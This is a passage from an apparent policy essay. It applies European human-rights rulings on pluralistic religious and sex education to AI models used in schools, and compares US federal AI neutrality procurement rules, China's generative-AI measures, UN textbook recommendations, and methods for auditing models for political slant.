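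The Danish law passed this test, and the court found no breach, according to Law and pluralism's summary of *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark*. Children were already hearing about sex from many sources, and the court accepted that the lessons mainly aimed to give them more accurate information. The law did not promote a particular kind of sexual behavior. The court also considered that Denmark heavily subsidized private schools, which gave parents another option.

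Norwegian parents had more success at the European Court of Human Rights in *Folgerø v. Norway* (2007). Until 1997, children in Norway could be fully exempted from separate lessons in Christianity. That year, Norway replaced those lessons with a joint subject on Christianity, other religions and philosophies, and parents could withdraw their children only from parts of it.

About half of the items in the curriculum were on Christianity alone. The court accepted this because of Christianity's place in Norwegian history, but objected to differences in how the subject treated Christianity and other beliefs. The law made a Christian upbringing the starting point, subject to parents' agreement, and required "thorough" knowledge only of Christianity. The curriculum gave students the opportunity to memorize the Ten Commandments but had no equivalent for other religions.

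The right to withdraw from parts of the subject did not solve the problem. Parents had to find out in advance what each lesson would contain, and often had to give reasons that might reveal private beliefs. Even then, a school might have the child watch a prayer instead of joining in.

The parents won, according to GI-ESCR's *Folgerø and Others V. Norway*, but eight judges dissented. In their opinion, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, they argued that the subject combined knowledge with mutual respect and promoted humanist values as well as Christian ones. The Danish case was also close. Before it reached the court, the commission examining it split 7–7, and its president's casting vote decided against the parents.

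In both cases, the court ruled without requiring evidence that lessons had changed what children believed. It examined laws and official guidance, and in *Folgerø* it did not review the textbooks or the actual teaching. The judgments therefore can't show whether pluralistic teaching keeps beliefs varied.

### Could the same test apply to a school's AI model?

The court's reasoning seems to cover a model that a public school gives its students, although neither case was about software. The state's duty applies to every function it takes on in education, and to how schools teach as well as what they teach. The Convention binds Estonia, so Estonia's national app would probably have to meet the standard, but a chatbot that a student chooses to use at home probably would not.

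The distinction in *Folgerø* could serve as a test for AI models. A model used in a Norwegian school could pass while spending more time on Christianity than on Islam. It would fail if it encouraged students to pray as Christians but described Muslim prayer only from the outside. Auditors could check for this by asking the model the same questions about each religion and comparing its answers.

Such a case would be harder to judge because there is no fixed text. The court could read Norway's curriculum, but a model's answers vary, and its provider can change them within days. A court would probably have to rely on the model's written instructions and a large sample of its answers.

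*Folgerø* suggests that governments also could not defend a slanted model just by pointing out that nobody meant it to be slanted. The court praised the intentions behind Norway's new subject but still found the arrangement unacceptable.

An exemption would be less useful for chatbots than it was in Norway, where parents struggled to predict what a teacher would cover. Nobody can list in advance what a chatbot will tell a child, so parents might need the right to refuse the tool altogether and get an equally good alternative for schoolwork.

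The standard also does little to prevent gradual homogenization. It protects convictions that are serious, coherent and important, which the court distinguishes from opinions and ideas. If a model slowly made students' essays or their opinions on transport policy more alike, parents would probably have no case.

### Official neutrality rules in the United States

The US government is using its buying power to influence models. In July 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the order prohibits manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for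 them or can readily see them.

The budget office put the order into practice with a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which mostly requires sellers to disclose information. They must provide documents describing the model and its acceptable uses, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also request the model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests, and details of any changes made to satisfy foreign governments. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

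The law firm Crowell & Moring calls the guidance relatively limited because it does not ban any particular model (*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). Hickok (2026) criticizes it for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Some agencies have gone further. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) bars default answers from favoring or disadvantaging "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for bias and recheck compliance every year, and the department can withhold payment if they don't fix a problem.

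One test uses pairs of prompts. An evaluator might request a speech for a Republican candidate and the same speech for a Democrat, then compare their quality and tone. A model that refused both requests would treat the parties equally but give users nothing, so evaluators also need to measure coverage.

The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, has proposed the toughest terms. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compare its March and June 2026 drafts. The June draft no longer names DEI as an example of dogma, but it would require contractors to "ensure" neutrality instead of making commercial efforts towards it. The government could test models without warning, and would have to reveal its questions and methods only if it acted against a contractor because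 of bias. It could also make a contractor that lost its contract pay for shutting the system down. The General Services Administration (2026) published the June version as a draft for comment.

In October 2026 the Pentagon issued its own contract templates, which, according to Harper, its buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

### Balance or control?

China regulates models much more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They also prohibit content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system.

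| | State textbook boards in the US | US neutrality order | China's interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Books for the state's public schools | Models that federal agencies buy | AI services for the Chinese public |
| Means of control | Approval and funding | Contracts and payment | Legal obligations |
| Standard | The state's list of topics and skills | Truthfulness and neutrality | Official values and banned content |
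| Who can choose something else | Private schools and other states | Everyone outside the federal government | Few people, since the rules cover all public services |

Supporters of neutrality rules can argue that the few companies supplying most models need some check, since several audits, including *POW*, have found a political slant. The American order lets users request a partisan answer, and it targets slants that developers introduce deliberately and keep hidden. A buyer who asks for bias tests may also find a slant that the developer had missed.

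The main objection is that whoever defines neutrality gains control over the answers. The order's only example of a dogma is one associated with the president's opponents. Under the June draft, a contractor could lose business by failing a test it had never seen, so it has a reason to avoid anything officials might dislike, much as a publisher may drop a topic to protect sales in a large state. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. If an independent body wrote the questions, they could stay secret without leaving the government of the day to judge neutrality.

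The order may hardly affect ordinary users if companies make a separate version for the government. But if they sell everyone the same model, federal standards could spread to private users, as Texas's textbook requirements spread to other states. Changes made for another government could reach American agencies in the same way, a possibility reflected in the budget office's question about foreign rules.

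The American order is a milder form of control than China's measures because it reaches fewer users and does not prescribe an official outlook. The agencies' documents set out requirements and methods but report no results. People still disagree about whether the order has made models more balanced or changed how varied their users' views are.

### Public standards and outside review

Openness could limit the power of whoever writes the standards. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights*, a United Nations study of history teaching, Shaheed (2013) argued for openness and objected to approving only one history textbook because this gives one narrative a monopoly. The objection also applies when a government permits several books but subsidizes one so heavily that schools choose it.

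Shaheed recommended that governments:

- publish standards that set goals for history teaching without dictating the content of books
- appoint curriculum committees openly and prevent conflicts of interest
- have independent experts review books from many publishers
- let teachers use at least 30% of class time for materials that the ministry has not approved
- change exams to match the new standards.

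A student with five textbooks to choose from still has to learn one particular account if only that account earns marks on the exam.

Two of Shaheed's examples show that cooperation between historians can either reduce differences or preserve them. French and German historians wrote a shared textbook with the same narrative for both countries, which could make French and German students more alike. Israeli and Palestinian researchers put their two narratives in separate columns and left a third column blank for students' own thoughts. Schools did not use this book openly because neither education ministry approved it, and textbooks that preserve a disagreement may be especially hard to get approved.

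Shaheed based these recommendations on human rights principles and examples, not on measurements of what students believed. Openness alone doesn't make a standard fair, since Rutherford's pro-Confederate checklist for textbooks was also public. Critics who can read a book can also organize against it, and in Japan and South Korea such opposition kept each country's most distinctive textbook out of almost every school.

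Public hearings give minorities a chance to object, but they also let organized campaigners demand changes. Shaheed wanted governments to consult different communities but leave the writing to historians.

### Published rules and audits for models

Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents are the closest equivalent to public curriculum standards, because outsiders can read them, criticize them and compare them with a model's answers. But publishing a rule doesn't show that the model follows it, or that following it would keep users' views varied.

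The American procurement rules create another kind of openness, which mostly benefits the buyer. Under the Department of Energy clause, for example, contractors give the government summaries of their bias tests on request. Parents and independent researchers would learn the results only if someone released them. Publishing them would cost little and would bring the system closer to Shaheed's recommendations.

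Independent audits provide better evidence because they measure what models do. *POW* found that the range of political positions Meta's Llama models would argue for grew from version 2 to version 4, eventually covering up to half of the political space it tested. No one could have learned this from reading the company's rules. The audit doesn't explain why the range grew, though, and the developers may not have been trying to widen it.

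A useful audit also has to be large. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 pairs of prompts and finds that the model gives the left the better answer in 55 pairs and the right the better answer in 45. A neutral model could easily produce this result by chance. The evaluator would need about 800 pairs to detect a true 55–45 slant reliably. Researchers can run that many automatically, but a parent or teacher trying a few questions would probably miss the slant. The evaluator would also need to repeat the audit whenever the provider changed the model.

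Most audits look for a slant in one model's answers. To measure variety, auditors would also have to compare the answers that different users get, including users of rival models. They could then report how many defensible views each answer covers and how much the answers differ between users. A model that gives everyone the same balanced list would score high on the first measure and low on the second.

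Researchers could test how balanced material affects students' beliefs by randomly assigning some classes a model that sets out several views and others a model that gives a single recommendation. They would have to measure the spread of opinions before the experiment and months after it, both within classes and between them, because balanced material could increase one while reducing the other.
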